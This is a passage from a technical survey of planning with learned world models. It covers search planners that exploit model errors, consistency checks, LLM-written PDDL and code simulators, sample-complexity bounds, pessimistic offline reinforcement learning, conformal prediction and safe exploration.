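Even so, CEM is reputed to cope well with model errors. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring it to gradient-based planning, which repeatedly adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 trajectories from PointMaze, in which an agent moves a ball through a maze. With gradient-based planning, the predicted distance to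 the goal kept falling, but the true distance in the simulator did not. With CEM, the two distances stayed almost equal.

PointMaze is an easy case for CEM, however. Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of 0% there with DINO-WM, against 52% on Wall with the same model family and planner. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated CEM the best of four planners for simulated navigation and real robot arms. Their ranking supports choosing CEM over the other three, but it does not show that CEM's plans are free of model errors selected by the search.

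Independent work confirms the weakness of gradient-based planning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, followed such a planner through 90 adjustment steps in a maze:

| Steps | Executed distance from the subgoal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between prediction and execution grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The model still picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, about twice as often as chance. Among eight plans produced by the search, it picked the best only 12% of the time, no better than chance.

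CEM also exploited a model in another team's study, *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026), which added a second, slower level of planning to LeWM. At this level, CEM chooses intermediate subgoals. Its choices brought the predicted final state about 20 times closer to the goal than the actions in a real solution did. But the predicted intermediate state was four times further from the one in the real solution, and the lower level could not make good use of it. With goals 50 steps away, the extra level reduced success from 53% to 39%.

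#### When more search helps

Other failures occur because the planner searched too little. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two causes by using the model to score a plan known to work. If that plan scores higher than every candidate CEM tried, CEM failed to find it. Otherwise, the model scores a failing plan at least as high as the working one.

In 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, CEM had missed a plan that the model scored better than the one CEM chose. This was true of none of the 67 failures on the Metaworld robot-arm tasks. The measure of distance to the goal was not at fault in Metaworld, because it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues applied it to images of what the robot actually reached. On predicted images, its AUROC was only 0.54.

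The results of a search four times larger fit this diagnosis. With DINO-WM, the larger search solved 70 of 96 Push-T problems, up from 62. On Metaworld it solved 43 of 112, down from 45, even though it lowered the predicted cost in nearly every task. With JEPA-WM, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, but this difference could be due to chance.

Jia and colleagues then made the Push-T model less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer bits, without changing the task or planner. With DINO-WM, the share of failures in which the model scored a failing plan above a successful one rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is the clearest evidence that the model's accuracy determines which kind of failure is most common.

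Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of CEM's 25 failures on Wall to too little search. Their account and Tian and colleagues' can both be right about the same failure, though they seem to conflict. Suppose the model gives an ideal path through the door a cost of 1, CEM's failing final plan a cost of 2, and an earlier working plan a cost of 3. CEM has then dropped a working plan for a failing one with a lower cost, and it has also missed the ideal path, whose cost was lower still.

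Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, also found that more search helps on Wall. With DINO-WM, increasing the search from 5 rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300 raised the success rate of a single plan from 16% to 65%. They compared only these two budgets, with somewhat different planner settings, so they would have missed a peak in between. By the end of the larger search, the model's score barely helped in choosing among the final candidates, since the top-scored one succeeded in 65% of episodes and a random one in 63%.

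*IMWM* (2026) reports that CEM with a limited budget still fails when its predictions are exact, so better predictions would not remove failures of this kind.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, uses the fact that a plan comes with its actions. If a plan tells a truck to drive 60 km but the predicted states show it only 30 km further on, then the plan and its prediction do not fit together. The check works as follows:

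1. Before planning, a small neural network learns from real recordings to infer the action between two consecutive states.
2. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts the states, and the network infers the actions from them.
3. The planner adds a penalty for the difference between the inferred and planned actions.

The models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five can lead from one state to the same next state. For example, moving two units right and then one up ends in the same place as moving one up and then two right. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

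The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × r

where r is the mean squared difference between the inferred and planned sums, and λ is a weight. Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 1 and an r of 5, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and an r of 1. The planner prefers the working plan if 3 + λ is less than 1 + 5λ, which means that λ must exceed 0.5. In practice the planner rescales λ in every round so that both terms vary by comparable amounts.

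The table shows the success of the final plan without replanning:

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
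| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates and lowered it in five of the other six. A user therefore has to measure the adversarial rate first by executing plans repeatedly from the same start, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot. On the three main tasks, the check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

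The check helps less when the planner replans. On Cube with replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81%. On Wall, the standard procedure already stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and the check made almost no difference (89% against 88%).

#### Related penalties

The closest earlier method is in *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which infers each individual action and reports gains with four world models on six tasks. When Tian and colleagues used individual actions as the target in their own system, it succeeded on Wall 64% of the time, compared with 76% for sums. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) also selects plans by whether actions and predicted states agree, and reports higher success on two robot benchmarks. *FICReg* applies a similar test while training the world model.

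*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a penalty that needs no second network. The model predicts the final state once directly and once through an intermediate state, and the planner penalises the difference. According to the paper, the penalty does not measure whether the plan achieves the task.

#### What agreement cannot prove

The same reservation applies to the round-trip check. Suppose no recording contains a locked door. The world model may then predict that the agent walks through one, and the second network will correctly infer "move forward" from the predicted states. The plan passes the check but fails when the agent executes it. No theorem limits how often this happens, and the evidence so far comes from one preprint that tests only simulated tasks.

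The planner can also exploit the second network, since it now searches for plans that satisfy both. Attackers have defeated many detectors of adversarial images in this way. With the check in place, doubling the search on Wall from 30 to 60 rounds lowered the success rate from 76% to 65%. Tian and colleagues do not explain the drop, but one would expect it if a longer search also selects plans that exploit the check's errors.

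## Can language models write planning models that are both broad and checkable?

People cannot find the errors that a planner will exploit by reading a neural world model. An action model is readable, but someone must first list its facts. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, could ease both problems. It is trained on text about trucks, kitchens and board games, and can write rules about them in a formal language.

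A planner can use a language model in three ways:

- Action model: the language model writes preconditions and effects in PDDL, and an ordinary planner searches with them.
- Code world model: the language model writes a simulator as a program, and the planner runs the program to get the next state.
- Direct simulation: the planner describes a state and an action in text, and the language model predicts the next state. Every step needs a new prediction.

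With PDDL or code, the language model only writes the world model, and ordinary software runs it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can then inspect the world model and replay it exactly, an advantage that direct simulation lacks.

Errors also build up when a language model simulates a world directly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared direct simulation with generated code in three small worlds whose true rules they had written by hand. The code predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while direct simulation predicted none of them exactly. The language models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller with the largest current models. The team was also testing its own software for building code models.

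Much larger models make such errors too. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, gave DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, a full map of a grid with two rooms. The model had to predict the legal moves at each step while planning a route, and only 40% of its routes avoided the walls and stayed on the grid. Adding corrected examples of single steps from 60 practice problems raised that share to 89%. But the corrections came from an exact simulator, and a user who needs a world model does not have one.

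### Writing an action model in PDDL

Systems that generate PDDL usually work in a loop:

1. A person describes the objects, facts and actions in ordinary language.
2. The language model writes the preconditions and effects. In *SPAR* (2025), a system for drones, it writes one action at a time.
3. A syntax checker returns any errors to the language model, which tries again.
4. A planner tries to solve a problem with the new model. If it fails, the language model receives the error message and revises the PDDL.

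*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) adds feedback from existing plans and from landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a problem must make true at some point.

Some language models still often get PDDL syntax wrong. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that a Gemma model wrote valid PDDL 92.5% of the time, GLM 4.7 Flash 37.7% and Llama 4 Scout 6.6%. The two weaker models often repeated the same faulty correction until they ran out of attempts.

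### A missing precondition

A planning model with perfect syntax can still have the wrong rules. Suppose a language model writes the delivery domain and gets the effects of Load right but leaves out one precondition. Its version requires the package to be at x, but not the truck.

The truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. The correct plan takes four steps, but the generated model permits a plan with three:

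| Step | Preconditions in the generated model | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load at B | package at B | truck at A; package on truck |
| Move from A to C | truck at A | truck at C; package on truck |
| Unload at C | truck at C; package on truck | truck at C; package at C |

A plan validator, such as the program VAL, runs a plan in the generated model. It checks each action's preconditions, applies the effects and checks whether the goal holds at the end. The three-step plan passes, which proves that it works in the generated model, but its first step fails on the real truck. The validator misses the error because it uses the same model as the planner.

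Replaying successful deliveries does not reveal the error either. As with the earlier truck model that had no preconditions, only a recorded failure would.

Another option is to check a general rule about states, such as that a package is always in exactly one place. Every state in the table obeys this rule, but checking it would catch a different mistake. If Load required the truck but not the package to be present, the truck could load at A while the package was at B, and the package would then be both on the truck and at B.

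An unnecessary precondition is easier to notice because the planner may find no plan and report an error. The repair loop therefore tends to correct rules that are too strict and leave those that are too permissive. SAM learning has the opposite bias, since it keeps every precondition that the data have not ruled out.

A validator also misses problems that involve facts outside the model. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give the example of a robot that cuts raw chicken on a board and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Each step meets its preconditions, but the salad is unsafe to eat. To detect such failures, they built a kitchen model that tracks contamination. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions of its 77 actions and 262 objects, and people reviewed and corrected them.

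Six language models then wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks without a planner. Depending on the language model, 29 to 56% of the plans contained a failure that violated no precondition. At most 17% had no errors.

### How accurate are the generated rules?

*Text2World* (February 2025) found that even the best language model had limited ability to write PDDL models from descriptions. Newer language models do much better, at least at repairing PDDL models. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested these language models on twelve competition domains with randomly added or missing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans, some of which should work and others fail at a given step. In some runs the language model received these plans with the faulty PDDL, and in others it received only the faulty PDDL.

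The comparison was with a symbolic program that looks for the smallest set of edits that satisfies every test plan:

| Method | Proposed edits that were correct | Errors fixed | Test plans satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (2024), PDDL only | 48% | 38% | 27% |
| GLM 5.2 (2026), PDDL only | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with test plans | 94% | 76% | 85% |
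| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), with test plans | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The symbolic program satisfies every test plan by design, yet it fixed fewer than half of the errors, because many different edits can satisfy the same plans and the program ignores the names of actions and facts. A language model can use the name "Load" as a clue that the truck must be present, but it does not reliably satisfy the test plans, even when it can see them. When GLM 5.2 could not see them, its repairs satisfied only 6% of the test plans in one domain. The domains are public, so the training data may include the correct versions.

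The goal also has to be right, because a planner with a sound action model still produces a working plan for the wrong task if the goal is mistranslated. Balyo, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six language models translated video game testers' goals correctly more than 92% of the time, and the best one did so 96% of the time.

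The initial state can be wrong too. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, had language models write PDDL for a house whose room connections were hidden. Some versions also received statistics, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The language models mostly wrote these into the PDDL as facts. The plans were valid in the written model, but the simulator rejected some of their steps. A cautious version that used only observed connections solved a similar share of problems with far fewer failed attempts, but the version that relied on the statistics needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model.

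### Writing a simulator as code

A programming language can express rules that are awkward in PDDL, such as the scoring of a card game. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), two systems from 2024, GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder, already had language models write and repair such simulators. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the method to two-player games, including games with hidden cards:

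1. The agent records five games.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the written rules and the recordings. It writes functions for the legal actions, the next state, the rewards and the end of the game.
3. Each recorded transition becomes a set of tests. When the code fails one, the language model receives the error report and writes a new version.
4. The system keeps several versions and mostly repairs those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when one version passes every test or the budget runs out.

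*Mind-Studio* (2026) uses a shorter loop, with at most three rounds of repair and up to 20 wrong predictions reported in each.

Lehrach and colleagues then tested the code on 10,000 transitions from new games. It was highly accurate for all five games in which players see everything. For games with hidden information, the results varied:

| Game | Calls to the language model | Accuracy on recorded games | Accuracy on new games |
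|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war | 144 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 78% | 75% |

The team invented Quadranto and Hand of war, so the language model could not have copied existing code for them. In the five games without hidden information, a planner using the generated code played about as well as one using the true rules. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its moves directly.

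Schwoebel and colleagues use a weaker test, calling a program "verified" if it runs without breaking general rules about the state, such as the earlier rule about packages. When a language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none had every rule right.

### What agreement with the data proves

A program that predicts every recorded transition could still be wrong elsewhere. How wrong it can be depends on its length, because there are fewer short programs than long ones. The argument is the one that gave the bound for SAM learning, with the 2^L programs of L bits in place of the 3^(2N) action models. With probability at least 1 − δ, any program of L bits that predicts m independent transitions correctly is wrong on at most a proportion ε of transitions from the training distribution, where

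ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For a 2,000-bit program, 10,000 transitions and δ = 5%, this bound is (1,386 + 3)/10,000, so with 95% confidence the program is wrong on at most about 14% of transitions. Specifying one of the 43 million truck models takes only about 25 bits.

Suppose a 20-step plan may fail at most 10% of the time. It stays within that limit if each step is wrong with probability at most 0.5%, since the 20 probabilities add up to at most 10%. Reaching that error rate takes 1,389/0.005 transitions, or about 278,000.

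The bound allows any way of encoding programs, provided the user fixes it before seeing the data. At eight bits per character, 2,000 bits is 250 characters, or a few lines of code. A language model can supply a different encoding, in which a program with probability p has a length of log₂(1/p) bits. If the model gives each of a program's 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a probability of one half, the program's length is 2,000 bits. Familiar rules need less data than unfamiliar ones under this encoding, because the model gives them higher probabilities and therefore shorter lengths.

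A separate test set is much more efficient. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) bounds the error of one fixed function that passes N independent tests at ln(1/δ)/N, with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, about 600 transitions are enough to bound the error at 0.5%. The test data must play no part in writing the program, so if the language model uses a failed test to repair the code, the repaired version needs new test data.

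#### Why planners find the remaining errors

Both bounds apply to the average error on the distribution the data came from. The 20-step calculation also assumes that the plan's steps resemble transitions from that distribution, but the planner chooses its own steps. Suppose the 0.5% of wrong predictions all concern one shortcut that doesn't exist. A planner that favors short routes will take it whenever it can, and every plan that includes it will fail.

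Aguilar Martín tested this with a small chess variant, adding a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent planners. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the code from a description that omitted this rule, and the code had to match about 40 random games.

It did so in 9 of 20 attempts, and in all 9, none of the recorded games ended by the extra rule. A planner using this code scored 34.5% against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. An equal opponent would score about 50%. When the description included the rule, the code passed in all 20 attempts and the planner scored 47.1%.

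With 117 random games instead of 40, there would be a 95% chance of recording at least one such ending, but this would only expose the error, not correct it. In ten attempts where the recordings did include such an ending, the language model never wrote code that matched every recording. In further tests, a larger GPT-5.4 model and examples chosen to show the rule did not help either. Language models therefore seem much more reliable at translating rules they receive in words than at inferring missing ones, though the test of a withheld rule used only one game and one family of language models.

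Testing on skilled play can reveal errors that random play misses. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, faulty code for inferring hidden information passed tests on 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a planner that used the true rules exposed the fault. A user without the true rules cannot run this planner, but could record skilled people playing instead.

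#### Why no method is certain to find the program

The bound applies only to a program that fits all the data. A language model searches for such a program by guessing and repairing, and in Gin rummy 500 calls were not enough to find one.

An efficient method that always succeeded would contradict Kearns and Valiant's result about the warehouse gate. The gate's finite-state machine can be written as a short program, and by the bound above, any short program that fits enough data predicts the gate well. The method would therefore learn such machines efficiently, which would break widely used encryption.

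A sound learner of unrestricted programs, like a sound learner of unrestricted DNF preconditions, would have to refuse every state missing from its data, because one more "if" statement can make any such state an exception.

### Letting data decide the preconditions

A language model can instead suggest which facts to record and leave the rules to a learning algorithm with a soundness proof. If asked what might prevent a truck from loading, it could suggest the weight on board, which the drivers in the earlier example never recorded. If people then measure the suggested facts, SAM learning can use them to learn the rules. The learned model is sound if the measurements are correct and the list of facts includes every one the true rules need.

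Irrelevant suggestions increase the amount of data needed but don't affect soundness. Twenty unnecessary facts about the truck would raise the requirement from 412 to about 3,050 trajectories, because the learner has to rule out each fact for each of the three actions. This number is valid only if the language model made its list before seeing the trajectories. Otherwise, the bound has to cover every list the language model might have made.

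*SkillWrapper* starts with no facts and compares attempts at the same action. If its current model predicts success for two attempts but one failed, a foundation model (a large pretrained network that handles text and images) proposes a fact that might distinguish them. The system keeps the fact if it helps explain all the recorded attempts, then learns preconditions and effects from the data.

However, the foundation model also judges from images whether each fact holds. *SkillWrapper* reduces the effect of wrong judgements by discarding rare outcomes as noise, but SAM's proof requires every judgement to be correct. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also combines proposals with data. Its language model proposes facts and the actions that change them, and the system tests each proposal by training a network to recognise the fact.

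A language model can also draft the whole action model. What survives of SAM's guarantee depends on how the system uses the draft:

| Use of the draft | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Delete learned preconditions that the draft does not contain | Nothing, unless the draft is right about them |
| Choose which actions to try next, then learn from the results | The learned model stays sound, but the trials themselves can fail |
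| Search for plans in the draft, then validate them in SAM's model | Every plan that passes will work |

Under SAM's usual assumptions, the last option makes the validator's proof apply to the real truck. The three-step plan from the faulty draft fails this check immediately, because SAM's version of Load requires the truck to be at B. If the draft has a plan and SAM's model has none, the first step that SAM's model forbids shows which action to test.

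## Can a planner stay where an expressive model is known to be accurate?

A SAM model allows only actions that the data have proved safe. A neural world model has no such restriction, so a planner can reach states where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. The equivalent precaution is pessimism, which means the planner assumes a bad outcome wherever the model might be wrong. R-Max instead is optimistic about untested actions.

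MOReL and MOPO, two offline reinforcement learning methods from 2020, applied pessimism to learned neural models. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without further trials in the real environment.

### MOReL: unknown actions lead to a dead end

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all pairs of a state and an action into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states is at most α. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it. The planner then searches in an altered model:

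- An unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which has no exit.
- In HALT, the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step.
- Known pairs keep their predicted next states and their rewards.

Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, and κ equals R. HALT is then worth −R/(1−γ), the lowest return that any real state could have, so replacing an unknown outcome with HALT never makes a policy look better than it is. Errors on known pairs still can, but the simulation lemma limits their effect. If the model has the right starting states, every policy satisfies

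value in the pessimistic model ≤ real value + 2γRα/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and α = 0.01, the model's estimate of a policy's value is at most 1.8 too high, where values can range from −10 to 10.

Pessimism can also rule out good policies. Let T be the step at which the best real policy first takes an unknown action. A perfect planner in the pessimistic model then loses at most

4γRα/(1−γ)² + 2R/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ]

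compared with that policy. In the same example, the first term is 3.6. The second is 2.4 if the best policy needs an unknown action after 20 steps, and 11.8 if it needs one after five. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better with actions missing from the data.

### MOPO: uncertain steps cost reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead of ending the rollout:

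r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error, and λ converts that error into lost future reward. If rewards are at most 1 in size and γ is 0.9, λ is γ/(1−γ) = 9. If u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, as the theory assumes, no policy is worth more in the penalised model than in reality. The value of the policy that MOPO finds is then at least the value of any other policy π minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts.

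In the earlier bridge example, the bridge works 85% of the time in reality and 95% in the model, and the reliable detour is worth 0.9. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the bridge's value to 0.85, so the planner correctly takes the detour. A penalty of 0.01 lowers it only to 0.94, so the planner takes the bridge. If the bridge really worked 95% of the time, the larger penalty would still make the planner take the detour, which would then be worth 0.05 less than the bridge.

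Unlike MOReL, MOPO allows a few risky steps if the reward justifies them. Yu and colleagues tested whether MOPO could go beyond the recorded behaviour. They took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and changed the reward so that the cheetah had to jump as well. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward, MOPO scored 4,017, and the same kind of method without the penalty scored 2,971. When a simulated ant had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, the best recorded trajectory scored 2,312, MOPO scored 2,531, and the method without the penalty scored 14.

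### Why models that agree can all be wrong

Both theorems require a bound on the model's true error, which a neural network doesn't come with. The implementations instead estimate this error with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and treat a pair as known if all four predictions are within a tuned distance of each other. In MOPO, each network also predicts a standard deviation for its prediction, and u is the largest of these. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

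Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is a reasonable warning sign, because training makes them all fit the data where it is plentiful, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble on recordings of a two-armed slot machine in which nobody had pulled the second arm. The networks disagreed about ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

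But the networks can share a mistake. Suppose all the recordings of a truck come from dry roads, and four networks predict its braking distance on ice as 19, 20, 20 and 21 metres. They differ by at most two metres, yet the true distance might be 60. Faulty data have the same effect. More networks trained on the mislabelled Wall recordings would have learned the same wrong rate.

SAM's proof also relies on agreement, but among all the models that fit the data, including the true model if it is in the class. An ensemble contains only a handful of networks from an enormous class, and because they are trained so similarly, they tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the true model.

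The planner makes this worse because it now searches for plans with high reward and low penalty, which favours steps where the ensemble is confident but wrong. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lower performance. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, calls ensemble variance "a diagnostic, not a certificate".

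### Where offline model-based methods stand

Most of these methods compete on D4RL, a benchmark with recordings of simulated walking robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. Ni and colleagues give these averages over twelve datasets:

| Method | Uses a world model? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL (2020) | No | 61.6 |
| MOPO (2020) | Yes, pessimistic | 70.3 |
| EDAC (2021) | No | 76.0 |
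| MOBILE (2023) | Yes, pessimistic | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY (2025) | Yes, without a penalty | 80.1 |
| VIPO (2025) | Yes, pessimistic | 83.6 |

Pessimistic models therefore still lead on this benchmark, though not by much. The original ideas are also still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a way equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

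Choosing the right amount of pessimism is still difficult. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines RAMBO, a method that trains the model itself to predict bad outcomes while still fitting the data. On one dataset, the pessimistic term had little effect at its usual weight of 0.0003, but at 0.05 the estimated values fell without limit. The paper's own method, ROMI, trains the model to predict next states about as bad as the worst state within a chosen distance of the recorded one, which is easier to control. ROMI raised the average score on the twelve D4RL datasets from 67 to 79. On a second benchmark, NeoRL, it averaged 52.5, barely above the 51.8 of CQL, which doesn't use a model.

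Ni and colleagues, who developed NEUBAY, question whether pessimism is needed. In their slot-machine example, the first arm pays out half the time, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the second arm, even if that arm always pays out. NEUBAY instead trains a policy with memory to do well on average across an ensemble of 100 models, so the policy tries the second arm briefly and keeps whichever is better. Adding a heavy penalty to NEUBAY lowered its D4RL average from 80 to 57, although on one dataset a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

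NEUBAY still depends on estimating where its models are accurate, because it stops a rollout when the ensemble disagrees more than it ever did on the recorded data. It also has to try the second arm in the real environment, which a user can't allow if one bad pull is unacceptable. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by testing the policies in the true environment. This is common practice, but a user who can't run such tests should expect lower scores.

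### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction replaces the ensemble's opinion with measured errors. It works with any model and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors:

1. Set aside 99 recorded transitions that played no part in training.
2. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual next state for each one, and sort the 99 errors.
3. For a miss rate of 10%, take the 90th smallest error as the bound.

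If a new transition comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, at or below the bound. In general, with n calibration errors and a miss rate of α, the bound is the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the bound is half a metre, the planner can keep the truck that far from every wall.

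A plan with 20 steps needs 20 bounds that all hold at once. The simplest approach is a union bound, which splits the allowed 10% miss rate equally, giving each step 0.5%. The bound for each step is then the error ranked 0.995(n + 1) from the smallest among n recorded trajectories. That rank can't exceed n, so the user needs at least 199 trajectories. With exactly 199, each bound is the largest error measured at that step. Another approach needs fewer trajectories because it gives each one a single score, its largest error over the 20 steps. With 99 trajectories, the 90th smallest score covers all 20 steps at once, although the bound is looser than necessary for the early steps.

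#### When the planner leaves the calibration data

The 90% applies to transitions like those in the calibration set. Suppose 94 of the 99 come from dry roads, with errors below half a metre, and five come from icy roads, with errors above five metres. The 90th smallest error is a dry one, so the bound is less than half a metre. This is fine for drivers who rarely meet ice. But if the icy road is shorter, the planner will choose it every time, and nearly every prediction error will exceed the bound.

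As with SAM's refusal rate, the miss rate is at most c × 10% if no kind of transition becomes more than c times as common. Here the planner makes ice about 20 times as common, so the limit is about 200%, which guarantees nothing. Searching also undermines the guarantee even if the weather doesn't change. Among 1,000 candidate plans, about 100 may exceed the bound, and the plans that look best can easily be among them.

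In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction that weights each calibration error by how much more common that kind of case has become. If the planner drives on ice half the time, each icy error counts about 19 times as much as a dry one, and the bound rises to the largest of the five icy errors. If it always drives on ice, only those five errors count, and there is no finite bound because guaranteeing a 10% miss rate requires at least nine. The user also has to know the weights to compute the bound, but the weights depend on the plan, and the plan depends on the bound.

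Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the bound during use, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. The long-run miss rate then approaches the target no matter how conditions change. But the method widens the bound only after a miss, so it can't prevent the first one.

### Learning continuous dynamics safely

Conformal prediction takes the data as given. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, let the learner collect its own data while keeping the system in a safe region with high probability. Each control is a short programme of movements with a few adjustable settings, and the user supplies at least one that is known to be safe. The learner then repeats these steps:

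1. Run the chosen control many times and estimate how often the system stays in the safe region.
2. Estimate the safety of other controls from the ones it has tested. The uncertainty, σ, grows with the distance from them.
3. Subtract a multiple of σ from each estimate, and keep only the controls that still have a safety probability of at least 1 − ε.
4. Test the remaining control with the largest σ, or stop if σ is below a tolerance η for all of them.

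The estimates in the second step assume that the probabilities change gradually with the settings, the time and the state. Formally, the probability density of the state must belong to a Sobolev space of order ν > max(n, m + 1)/2, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of settings. The user also needs an upper limit on how sharply the safety probabilities can vary. Setting it too high slows learning, while setting it too low invalidates the proof. The system must also be resettable, so the learner checks that each run will probably end in a state that allows a reset.

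Under these assumptions, with high probability, every control the learner tests or approves for later use meets the safety limit. The limit applies to each moment separately. With ε at 10%, a different 10% of runs could be outside the safe region at each of ten moments, so every run would leave the region once.

Meeting the proof's conditions also takes many test runs. For very smooth systems, the number of controls to test grows with 1/η³, where η is the tolerance, and the number of runs per control grows with the cube of the number of controls. Halving the tolerance can therefore require eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each.

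Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on one simulated system, an object moving in a square with random disturbances that are strongest around one point. Each control consisted of two directions of travel, followed by an automatic return to the centre. After 1,000 rounds, they compared predicted and actual safety probabilities across the whole range of controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 with ε at 10%, 0.37 with ε at 50%, and 0.002 with no safety limit. An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability. It was this large because the learner with ε at 10% had explored only a small area, and its estimates fall towards zero far from tested controls. Errors of this kind make safe controls look unsafe, so they limit the choice of controls but do not reduce safety. The method does not yet cover abrupt changes, such as a collision.

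### Asking for help

A learner can't always start with a safe control or reset after a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two untested actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without more information, no learner can reliably choose the right one. The paper's agent can therefore ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

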